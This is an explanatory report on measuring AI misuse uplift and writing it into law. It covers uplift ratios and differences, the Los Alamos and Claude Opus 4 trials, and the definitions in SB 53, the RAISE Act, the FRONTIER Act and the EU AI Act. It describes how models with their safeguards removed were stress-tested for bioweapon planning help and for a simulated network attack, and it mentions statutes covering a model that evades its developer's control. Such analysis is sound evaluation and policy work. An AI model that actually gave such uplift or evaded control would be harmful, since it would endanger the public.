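# AI Misuse Uplift as a Legal Threshold: Baselines, Trials and Proof

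## What uplift is and what a legal threshold for it must specify

Uplift is the increase in an actor's chance of causing a specified harm that is due to access to an AI model. The term is used mostly about biological, chemical and cyber attacks, where the worry is that a chatbot able to explain, plan and troubleshoot could help an unskilled person solve problems that a search engine would not. AI companies promise extra safeguards once a model gives "meaningful" or "significant" help, and recent American statutes refer to models that materially contribute to mass casualties. These standards all depend on comparing what an actor could do with and without the model, so a model that repeats information found in any library may produce alarming text and still give no uplift.

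*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day task: getting bacteria to produce a particular protein. They were randomly assigned to two groups of five. The control group had the internet, and the AI group had the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model. This design is called a randomized trial, because the groups differ only by chance and by the thing being tested. One person in the control group and three in the AI group succeeded on the first attempt. After everyone who had failed tried again, the totals were three and four.

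Two formulas turn such results into a measure of uplift:

Uplift difference = P(success with the model) − P(success at the baseline)

Uplift ratio = P(success with the model) ÷ P(success at the baseline)

The baseline is the set of tools and information the actor is assumed to have without the model. Both probabilities must refer to the same actor, task and time limit, because small changes in these matter. On first attempts at Los Alamos, the difference between them was 40 percentage points and their ratio was 3. With a second attempt allowed, the difference fell to 20 points and the ratio to about 1.3, although the people, model and bacteria were the same.

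Romero-Severson and colleagues write that "the notion of uplift is not well defined," though they think it becomes clearer once someone has described the actor, the actor's motives and the resources available. Institutions also use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organization RAND counts any gain in human performance as uplift, the UK's AI safety institute reserves the word for harmful tasks, and OpenAI has applied it to improvements from one model version to the next.

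### Ratio and difference

The two measures can rank two models in opposite order. For example, model A might raise an actor's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, while model B raises it from 20 to 30 percent.

| | Baseline | With model | Ratio | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (hypothetical) | 0.001% | 0.003% | 3 | 0.002 |
| Model B (hypothetical) | 20% | 30% | 1.5 | 10 |
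| Los Alamos, first attempt | 20% | 60% | 3 | 40 |
| Los Alamos, within two attempts | 60% | 80% | 1.3 | 20 |

Model A is twice as alarming as model B on the ratio and 5,000 times less alarming on the difference.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm per success. If access to a model changes only P, the added harm is N × h × (P with the model − P at the baseline), so it depends on the difference between the two probabilities, not their ratio. With 1,000 attempts a year, model A adds an expected 0.02 successful attacks and model B adds 100.

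The other two terms can still reverse the ranking. If model A's task were a pandemic that would kill ten million people and model B's a poisoning that would kill fifty, model A would add 200 expected deaths per attempt and model B would add 5. A model can also change N or h. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates "efficacy uplift" (a better chance per attack) from "volume uplift" (more attacks) and "target uplift" (larger and better defended victims). A model that let the same criminals launch ten times as many attacks, and changed nothing else, would multiply the total harm by ten without changing P.

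Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, nonetheless propose the ratio as the primary measure. They argue that a ratio has no units, so it allows comparison between studies that score different things, and that "five times as likely" is easy to grasp. When the baseline is zero, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a sign that the person lacked the capability before. But a small trial can easily record zero successes when the true rate is well above zero. If none of 20 control participants succeeds, their underlying rate could still be as high as about 14 percent.

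The ratio does have an advantage when a trial covers only part of an attack. Anterola and colleagues treat an attack as a chain of stages that must all succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose an AI model raises the chance of completing the first stage from 20 to 60 percent, and the remaining stages together succeed once in a thousand tries with or without it. The overall chance rises from 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. The ratio is still 3, but the difference has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 0.04. A legislator who read the laboratory result as a 40-point rise in the chance of a successful attack would overestimate the increase by a factor of a thousand.

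Both measures appear in published proposals. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold ratio as an example of the smallest effect worth designing a trial to detect. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for AI companies' tests, gives a rise of at least 30 percentage points among novices as an example of a trigger for concern. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* sets out a way to estimate risk from a rise in the number of science graduates able to make a pathogen. The first-attempt result at Los Alamos would meet the 30-point threshold but not the fivefold one.

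### Current thresholds

Company policies mostly contain no such figures. In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a comparison of its members' biological thresholds. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports that all of them qualify uplift as "significant," "meaningful," or "material," so developers must judge for themselves how much is acceptable. Meta's entries in the brief's table use the word "sufficient" to describe capabilities, which also needs a number. The Forum concedes that this subjectivity makes it hard to compare companies' thresholds, and suggests that the industry agree on what "significant" means.

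That had not happened a year later. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed even the lower of its two chemical and biological thresholds. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company added that "many models already" gave "significant help" toward novel weapons if the upper threshold was read literally, but that this reading missed the risks its policy was about.

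US aviation rules require that failures preventing continued safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites this rule as an example of a numerical threshold. It argues that a prediction containing the word "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong than one with a figure, so its author learns less from it. The argument for vaguer wording is that a false number may be worse than none. Aviation regulators have decades of flights to count, whereas the Frontier Model Forum considers thresholds stated directly in terms of risk too uncertain to apply reliably to biology. This argument concerns how precise a threshold can be, and it does not justify leaving out the parts that anyone can already specify.

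### What a threshold must fix

A legal threshold for uplift must specify eight things: the harm, the actor population, the baseline, the outcome measured, the size of effect, the degree of certainty, who bears the burden of proof, and who decides. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives a researcher's version of this list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift. That version ends with the rule for calling an effect material, but a law must also specify who bears the burden of proof and who decides.

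The harm is the easiest part of a threshold to specify. California's statute, for example, counts deaths and injuries above 50 people or damage above a billion dollars. The actor population, meaning the kind of person whose uplift is at issue, is harder to specify. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies agree that people with little scientific training are important to consider, but agree less about trained experts. Trials also can't recruit terrorists, so they rely on stand-ins such as students and professionals. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running human uplift studies, and heard that these stand-ins differ from real attackers in motives and constraints. Skill with AI also matters. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift for someone who had never used a chatbot, but possibly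 a lot for the same person after six months' practice.

A baseline may be today's internet or, as in some company policies, the tools of an earlier year. Paskov and colleagues distinguish the baseline from the control group that represents it in a trial. The distinction matters because an internet-only control group (people who may use the web but no AI model) represents a world without the model only if its members do not use chatbots. Control patients in a drug trial usually cannot get the drug, but participants in an uplift study can open a chatbot at home, which would make the measured uplift too small.

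The outcome measured may be a written plan, a laboratory procedure or a test score, none of which is an attack. Researchers also have to pick a single route to the harm to make a study possible. One of the practitioners pointed out that a finding of no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on any other.

A legal threshold must state the size of effect it requires, whether that size is a ratio or a difference, and whether it applies to the tested task or to the whole attack. Someone could apply a threshold of "a 30-point rise in the share of science students who complete this procedure within a week," but not one of "meaningful uplift," which specifies none of these things.

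### How sure a trial can make anyone

A trial of ten people is too small to rule out chance. If ChatGPT had made no difference at Los Alamos, and the four people who succeeded at the first attempt would have done so anyway, random assignment alone would still have put at least three of them in the AI group about 26 percent of the time. A confidence interval gives the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. For the first attempts at Los Alamos, a standard 95 percent interval for the difference in success rates runs from about −16 to +73 percentage points, so the model may have slightly hindered people or greatly improved their chances. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the study as a pilot and say it had too few participants for a statistically significant result. They also let staff help anyone who was stuck.

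Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting model B's rise from 20 to 30 percent needs about 290 people in each group, at the usual 5 percent significance level (the share of trials that would find an effect if the model had none). The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had 110 participants in all. For the same chance of detecting model A's rise from 1 to 3 in 100,000, a trial would need close to 800,000 people per group, so no one will run it. Evidence about very rare successes has to come from easier tasks plus a model of how those tasks relate to an attack.

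Researchers disagree about which error to guard against. Vaccaro and colleagues want 95 percent power, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead tightens the significance level to 0.5 percent for new causal claims, because false positives set bad precedents in a young field. Meeting both standards would take about 740 people per group for model B. Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that formal hypothesis tests make sense here at all, since people vary so much in aptitude and motivation. They would rather record in detail where participants get stuck and how the model helps. That is sensible for studying how uplift works, but an official who has to answer yes or no needs a rule, fixed in advance, for turning the data into a finding.

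*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a useful template sentence for reporting a finding, with blanks for the population and task, the kind of AI access, the effect with its confidence interval, the outcome, the comparison and the period. For the Los Alamos study, it would read roughly: "Among laboratory employees with no bench experience, adding ChatGPT o1 to internet access changed first-attempt completion of a three-day procedure by +40 percentage points (−16 to +73), compared with internet access alone." Even with every blank filled, a regulator could not tell from this sentence whether the model had crossed a legal threshold.

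### The legal choices

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule is defined in advance, like a speed limit of 65 miles an hour. A standard, such as the duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves a judge or an official to decide what it means in each case. The aviation figure is a rule, while "significant uplift" is a standard. Rules give clear notice but become outdated. Gupta and colleagues, for example, expect that researchers will have to recalibrate their numerical cut-offs as models improve.

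Law can also intervene before or after harm occurs. Advance regulation may require a developer to test a model, add safeguards or hold back its release. In a liability case, a court decides after the harm whether the developer must pay. The regulator needs an estimate of uplift across a whole population of possible attackers, whereas the court needs to know what happened in one attack.

A standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be. In an ordinary US civil trial, the plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely than not true. Some civil claims, including fraud in many states, require clear and convincing evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. When a US agency regulates in advance, courts generally accept its factual conclusions if the record reasonably supports them. A significance level doesn't translate directly into any of these standards,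 because it is a false alarm rate, not the probability that uplift exists.

When the evidence is thin, the burden of proof decides the outcome. Whichever side bore that burden would lose on the Los Alamos data, which come from ten people. A regulator could not use them to prove uplift, and a developer could not use them to prove its absence, because that would require the estimate's whole uncertainty interval to lie below the level of concern. Anthropic's policy puts the burden on the developer, who should offer "a compelling argument that there is no significant increase" in the likelihood of catastrophe.

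At present, developers usually judge their own models. Anterola and colleagues describe the result in April 2026, when two companies assessed similar models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 tries. OpenAI classed the model as "High" under its policy and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 tries but triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, which contained no cyber threshold.

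Ten cases show where these choices cause trouble. The California and New York statutes and the FRONTIER Act raise the question of what counts as public information, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds raise the question of which baseline to use. Two biology trials from February 2026 gave different answers about uplift, while Amazon's CBRN study shows how much depends on who is tested and how the decision is made. In AI-run cyberattacks, the model carries out most of the attack, which makes it harder to describe as helping a human actor. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, on support for terrorist groups, concerns vague wording, and *United States v. Progressive*, on an article about the hydrogen bomb, concerns restrictions on compiling public facts. With the H5N1 bird flu papers, expert judgment took the place of a fixed rule. The benzene and Bendectin cases concern the use of statistics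 as legal proof. The last case is the aftermath of an attack, where the problem is proving that a model contributed to it.

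## California, New York and the FRONTIER Act: statutes that exclude public information

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It applies to companies that train very large general-purpose models, using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and avoid misleading statements about "catastrophic risk." New York's legislature copied the definition of catastrophic risk nearly word for word, and the sponsors of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, kept most of it. California's definition therefore determines much of what American law means by dangerous help from an AI model. It does not use the word "uplift," and its nearest equivalent to a baseline is a clause that excludes information already available to the public.

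### California's definition

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model "will materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

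The statutes quantify only the harm, and their thresholds apply to each incident separately. Twenty attacks that each killed 40 people would cause 800 deaths, but none would reach the threshold. A model that made small attacks more frequent could therefore do great damage without posing a catastrophic risk in the legal sense.

"Foreseeable" comes from negligence law, where it means what a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have anticipated. "Material" has no settled meaning for risks of this kind. Suppose a developer estimates that releasing a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 100,000 people. A lawyer who takes "material" to mean "reasonably likely" would disregard that risk. A lawyer who multiplies probability by harm, as Anterola and colleagues do, would get ten expected deaths a year and might consider the risk material.

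SB 53 also uses "material" in the phrase "materially contribute," but does not specify which test of contribution applies. Under a strict test, conduct contributes to harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. California juries in ordinary injury cases start from a looser test, under which the conduct must be a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. The choice of test matters for uplift. If an attacker who already had a 90 percent chance of success follows a model's instructions and succeeds, the model contributed in the everyday sense, although it cannot have raised his chances by more than 10 percentage points. SB 53 also excludes harm that a model causes together with other software if the model "did not materially contribute," but this only repeats the requirement.

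"Expert-level assistance" describes the quality of the help, whereas uplift describes its effect on the recipient. A virologist may gain almost nothing from an expert-level answer, while a beginner may gain a great deal from patient help at the level of a good teaching assistant, which on a literal reading is not expert-level. The statute also does not specify the kind of expert, who could be a laboratory technician or a former weapons scientist. The phrase is practical for testing, however, because a tester can compare a model's answers with those of specialists without recruiting hundreds of people for a trial.

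### The exclusion

SB 53 then excludes some risks from the definition, including the risk from information that a model outputs if that information is otherwise "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from "a source other ..." The statute defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, which describes every major chatbot.

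The clause has a precursor in SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 excluded harms from information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" without the model. SB 53, also by Senator Scott Wiener, gained its exclusion late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the exclusion among amendments meant to answer opponents of the bill, along with the removal of mandatory audits and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new clause added a test of the information's form but dropped the reference to an ordinary person. This made it less precise, because the older wording named an actor whose access a court could consider.

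The exclusion is sensible in purpose, since a state has little reason to regulate a model for repeating an encyclopedia and developers need some assurance that it won't. But the existence of a public source doesn't show that a particular person would have found it, understood it and used it successfully without the model, which is what uplift depends on. Four examples show how much availability and uplift can differ.

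The exclusion clearly applies when a model reproduces a page verbatim from a textbook that many libraries hold. The reader gains little except saved time. The harder cases are a source whose only copy is in a library abroad and an article that a publisher charges for. SB 53 does not specify how hard a source can be to obtain before it stops being publicly accessible.

Suppose a model reads fifty scattered papers, each containing one piece of a method, and puts the pieces in order. Every fact is public, but the assembled method is not. The exclusion covers the synthesis if "information" means the individual facts, but not if it means the answer the user sees, because no existing source presents that answer in a similar form. The text favors the second reading, which makes the exclusion narrower. The legislature wrote "a source" and "in a substantially similar form," and the words about form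 would add almost nothing if scattered facts were enough. The legislature also told courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes.

To be covered, a summary of published literature would have to amount to expert-level help toward a weapon and contribute materially to mass harm. That weakens an objection developers could raise, that summarizing literature is one of the most ordinary things their models do. *United States v. Progressive* involved the free-speech question of whether the government may restrict a compilation of public facts at all.

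The exclusion is harder to apply to interactive troubleshooting. Suppose a user describes a failed experiment, and the model asks two questions and names the most likely cause. The sentence naming that cause may appear in a manual, but the user did not know that this sentence, out of hundreds, applied to their experiment. SB 53's definition covers "assistance," while its exclusion covers only "information." Courts usually presume that a legislature means different things by different words. On that presumption, diagnosing a fault or checking someone's work is assistance but not information, so the exclusion does not cover it. A developer would reply that a chatbot outputs text and that text is information. That argument is weakest for models that act as agents, because a model that places an order or runs a program does more than provide information.

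The distinction could decide whether trial evidence counts. A trial with an internet-only control group, like the one at Los Alamos, estimates how much AI helps beyond what people manage in practice with public sources. Even if that effect were large and well measured, a developer could argue that every fact the participants used was available online. If a court read "information" broadly, the exclusion would defeat the most direct evidence of uplift that researchers know how to collect.

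The last example is an answer available only from another company's chatbot. Under California's text, a foundation model clearly does not count as a public source, so a developer cannot defend its model by pointing to a rival's. Without this rule, developers could use each released model to excuse the next, and everything that a single free model with no safeguards could explain would count as public.

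The rule has two gaps, however. If someone posts a chatbot's answer on a website, a court would have to decide whether the source is the website or the chatbot. Also, a specialized AI tool, such as a protein-design program trained only on biological data, may not be a foundation model, in which case its freely available output counts as public information even though an AI produced it.

### What New York copied and Congress changed

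New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the amended version signed in March 2026, repeats California's definition and its exclusion, including the phrase "substantially similar form." It takes effect in January 2027. Courts in the two states would face the same four puzzles and might resolve them differently.

New York added a requirement that developers describe their frameworks "in detail." Its act also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm, which gives developers an opening to contest material contribution. The act's section on rulemaking authority may let the Department of Financial Services explain the terms. California has less room to do this. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates to definitions every year, but only to those that determine which models and companies the law covers, so nobody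 is required to revisit "expert-level."

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23, 2026 (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill is H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, had largely followed the states' definition of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act departs from that definition in the part that matters most for uplift.

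Where California requires expert-level assistance, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires "assistance that is not publicly available." Dropping "expert-level" brings in less advanced help, such as a teaching assistant's. In principle, the Act's standard is closer to uplift, because it depends on what the model adds to what people already have. The Act also adds "cyber" weapons to the list of weapons, without defining the term. This covers a model that helps a human hacker, which the state laws miss because they cover a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

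Read literally, however, the drafting excludes a model's own help once a company releases the model to everyone, because that help is then publicly available. A court would surely resist a reading that made release a defense. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* is not law, but its wording is better because "assistance not otherwise publicly available" implies a comparison with sources other than the model.

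The bill also keeps California's exclusion for public information, so it tests availability twice, against two baselines. The exclusion does not count other foundation models as public sources, while the new phrase about assistance does not mention them. If a user could get the same troubleshooting help from a competitor's free chatbot, the exclusion would not protect the developer. But the developer may not need it, because help that anyone can get from the competitor is arguably "publicly available" and so never meets the definition. On this reading, the federal threshold would rise every time a company released a capable model without safeguards. Copying the exclusion's words "other than a foundation model" into the phrase about assistance would prevent this.

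### The European wording

European law covers similar risks without an exclusion for public information. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk." It ties that term to the capabilities of the most advanced models and to serious effects on, among other things, public health, safety and security, but sets no minimum number of deaths. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary document that companies can use to show compliance, gives more detail. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, the Code refers to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. It uses similar wording for cyberattacks.

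This is closer to a definition of uplift than anything in the American texts. It requires a comparison, because a barrier can only be lower than it was before, and it specifies whose barriers matter. It also covers acquiring and distributing a weapon, where SB 53 mentions only creation and release. An official applying the Code could weigh a synthesis of fifty papers or an hour of troubleshooting without first deciding whether it was information. A developer could still argue that public sources had already made the barrier low, but the official would weigh that with the other evidence about the size of the effect. The drawback of this flexibility is that the threshold depends entirely on the word "significantly", with no number attached.

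The EU AI Act's systemic-risk duties apply only to general-purpose models, which must display "significant generality." Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model meets this test if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. A biological design model that outputs only DNA or protein sequences fails the second part, even if it would be useful for designing a pathogen. But the guidelines call this criterion indicative, and a model that can design genomes, proteins and RNA arguably performs many distinct tasks, so it is unsettled whether the duties could apply to one. California's definition of a foundation model has the same weakness because it requires "generality of output." A biological design model may therefore escape regulation in California while its output counts as a public source that excuses other models.

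### What depends on the definition

The same phrases do different jobs in these laws.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine or civil penalty | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, in force January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
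| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill under revision | 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million per violation per day for disobeying an order to stop a model | Yes, by order of the Secretary of Commerce |
| EU AI Act | In force | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, the Commission may request restriction, withdrawal or recall |

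Vague statutory wording does little harm when the law requires developers to publish their own frameworks. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the developer chooses them. The Assembly committee called this a "very light-touch approach" that prescribes no particular standards. Two companies could set thresholds that differ tenfold and both comply. However, the law creates a perverse incentive to avoid numerical thresholds. A company that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, so a numerical threshold exposes it to more legal risk than a promise to act on "significant" uplift.

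Reportable incidents include harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk." After a biological attack, a developer in New York would have 72 hours to report that its model had helped, starting when it had grounds for a reasonable belief that this was so. The developer would have to judge whether the model contributed materially, what level of help it gave, and whether what the attacker learned was publicly available. A company that sincerely reads "information" broadly could conclude that it has nothing to report. Because the threshold is 50 victims, an attack that killed twelve people with a model's expert help would not, on the natural reading, be a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Legislators could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring a report when there is credible evidence that a model was used in a mass-casualty attack, without requiring a finding of uplift.

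Europe has a comparable difficulty. The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report "serious incidents," which it defines as those in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* states that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a software repository, and suggests that legal uncertainty about the duty's scope may be partly why.

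Before imposing a penalty, a judge has to decide that the company's interpretation was wrong, not merely unusual. Fair notice then becomes a constitutional matter, the subject of *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. Under SB 53, statements about risk are lawful if they are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances, but the statute has no similar defense for failing to report an incident.

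### Orders to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act attaches the largest consequence to the definition. Under the July text, the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The Secretary may issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too immediate to allow it. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, which the Secretary must hold and decide within 30 days. The government bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A provisional order lapses after at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding. Violating either order can cost $10 million a day, and a willful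 violation can mean up to ten years in prison.

The Secretary's power to stop a model depends on the word "imminent," which the bill defines weakly. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk." A catastrophic risk is by definition a chance of future harm, so if that chance exists today, the risk is present, even if the attack is unlikely to come for ten years. Read this way, "imminent" excludes almost nothing, and the Secretary could stop any model that met the ordinary definition of catastrophic risk. The drafters presumably meant that the harm should be close, and could have written that. The bill's rule on urgent incident reports comes nearer to that meaning when it refers to "an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury."

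The Secretary also does not have to weigh a model's benefits against its risk. The bill would create independent auditors who must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor who finds that a model fails this test in a way that poses an imminent risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary can act without a referral.

A provision on technical methods could bring uplift measurements into the decision. If the Secretary has published methods bearing on the finding, a final order must include an assessment that applies them. The Secretary could therefore publish a decision rule in advance, specifying which actors to test, what baseline to use, and how large an effect counts. However, the Secretary does not have to publish any methods, and a provisional order does not require an assessment. The exception for provisional orders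 is reasonable in a real emergency, when there is no time for a months-long trial, but it means the first 45 days of a shutdown could rest on expert judgment alone.

Courts may not block a provisional order before a final one exists, except on constitutional claims. The federal district court in Washington, D.C. can set aside a final order if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion," or contrary to law. This standard is lenient on questions of fact, so a modest trial supported by expert opinion might be enough. But since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law. A Secretary with excellent evidence of uplift could therefore lose because a judge held that help available from a rival's chatbot is "publicly available."

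This wording may still change. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, 2026, with the full text to follow. The future of the state definitions depends partly on the outcome, because the July bill would bar states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. Illinois has enacted its own frontier-AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California is considering further measures. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes state recommendations of November 18 for baseline standards that California itself would set, and criticizes the new proposals for all assuming that someone can recognize an imminent catastrophe.

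On the same day as Trahan's release, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a competing bill, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, establish civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections. Jacobs said it would include emergency authority over models that "pose a serious and immediate danger." That phrase improves on "a present or impending catastrophic risk" by applying the urgency to the danger itself, but it doesn't specify a baseline. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the legislative text.

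## Anthropic's and OpenAI's own thresholds: which baseline the model is compared with

California and New York let each large developer choose the thresholds in its own safety framework, so the working definitions of uplift are the companies' own. Some of these definitions specify a baseline by year, which the state statutes do not. Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how a company applied such a definition to a finished model. Few other cases show this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a July 2025 tally of seven developers, lists Anthropic as the only one that had reported a human uplift trial.

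### The Claude Opus 4 trial

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company to adding safeguards once a model reached certain capabilities. Its CBRN-3 threshold applied to models that could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy compared attackers who had full access to the model with attackers who had "2023-level online resources." Anthropic assumed that both groups had funding and up to a year, but no specialized expertise at the start.

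A model over the threshold needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which included tighter security against theft of the model and filters that block help with biological weapons. The filters target long, repeated assistance. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company did not design them to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts, such as the formula of a known nerve agent. California's exclusion for public information has a similar aim.

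Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes the trial. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had "basic internet resources," and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%. Anthropic reported that the Sonnet 4 group scored 1.70 times as high as the control group and the Opus 4 group 2.53 times as high.

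Anthropic had also set two numerical thresholds. A ratio of 2.8 or less would mean acceptable risk, and a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below the first threshold. Anthropic nevertheless judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3" and released the model with the stronger protections, while Sonnet 4 kept the ordinary ones.

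The caution was reasonable, because a trial this small cannot separate 2.53 from 2.8. Whether the trial supports treating the two models differently depends on what the "±" means, which Anthropic did not define. If it is the spread among individual participants, with nine people per group, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.7 to 3.8 for Opus 4 and from 1.1 to 2.6 for Sonnet 4, so only Sonnet 4's range would fall below the 2.8 threshold. If it is a 95 percent interval around each average, the range for Sonnet 4 extends to about 3.0, and the trial alone could not rule out the threshold for either model.

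No model could have reached the upper threshold, a ratio of 5, because the control group scored 25 percent and even a perfect score in the other group would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic offered an alternative trigger, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means a difference of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to reach, because the largest possible difference was 75. A company or regulator that sets a threshold as a ratio has to check that the control group's score is low enough for a model to cross it.

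These scores also measure partial progress, so a score of 63 percent does not mean that a plan has a 63 percent chance of working. Every participant in the trial made at least one critical failure, with or without Claude. If success means a plan free of critical failures, all three groups had a success rate of zero, the uplift difference was zero, and the ratio was undefined. Partial scores are more informative than zeros for everyone, but Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world, and that a written plan is a weak proxy for an attack.

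The trial alone did not settle the matter. Outside experts who tested Opus 4 reported substantially increased risk in some parts of the process. Anthropic had also decided, after releasing its previous model, to apply protections to its next most advanced one even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. That decision may be sensible, but it makes the case weaker evidence that a threshold can be based on a trial result.

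The most important mismatch here is that the policy's baseline was the online resources of 2023, while the control group used whatever "basic internet resources" were available at the time of the trial. According to a footnote in the policy, the comparison with 2023 is "hard to make in practice" and the threshold is conceptual. If the web had become more useful since 2023, the control group would have scored higher than a 2023 group, and the reported 2.53 would understate uplift as the policy defined it.

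### How the companies word the comparison

The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' biological thresholds as they stood in May 2025. Four of these thresholds show how much the baselines differed.

| Company | Person receiving the help | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic (CBRN-3) | Person with a basic STEM background | Online resources of 2023 |
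| Amazon | Person who is not a subject-matter expert | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Google DeepMind | "Low-resourced actor" | None named |

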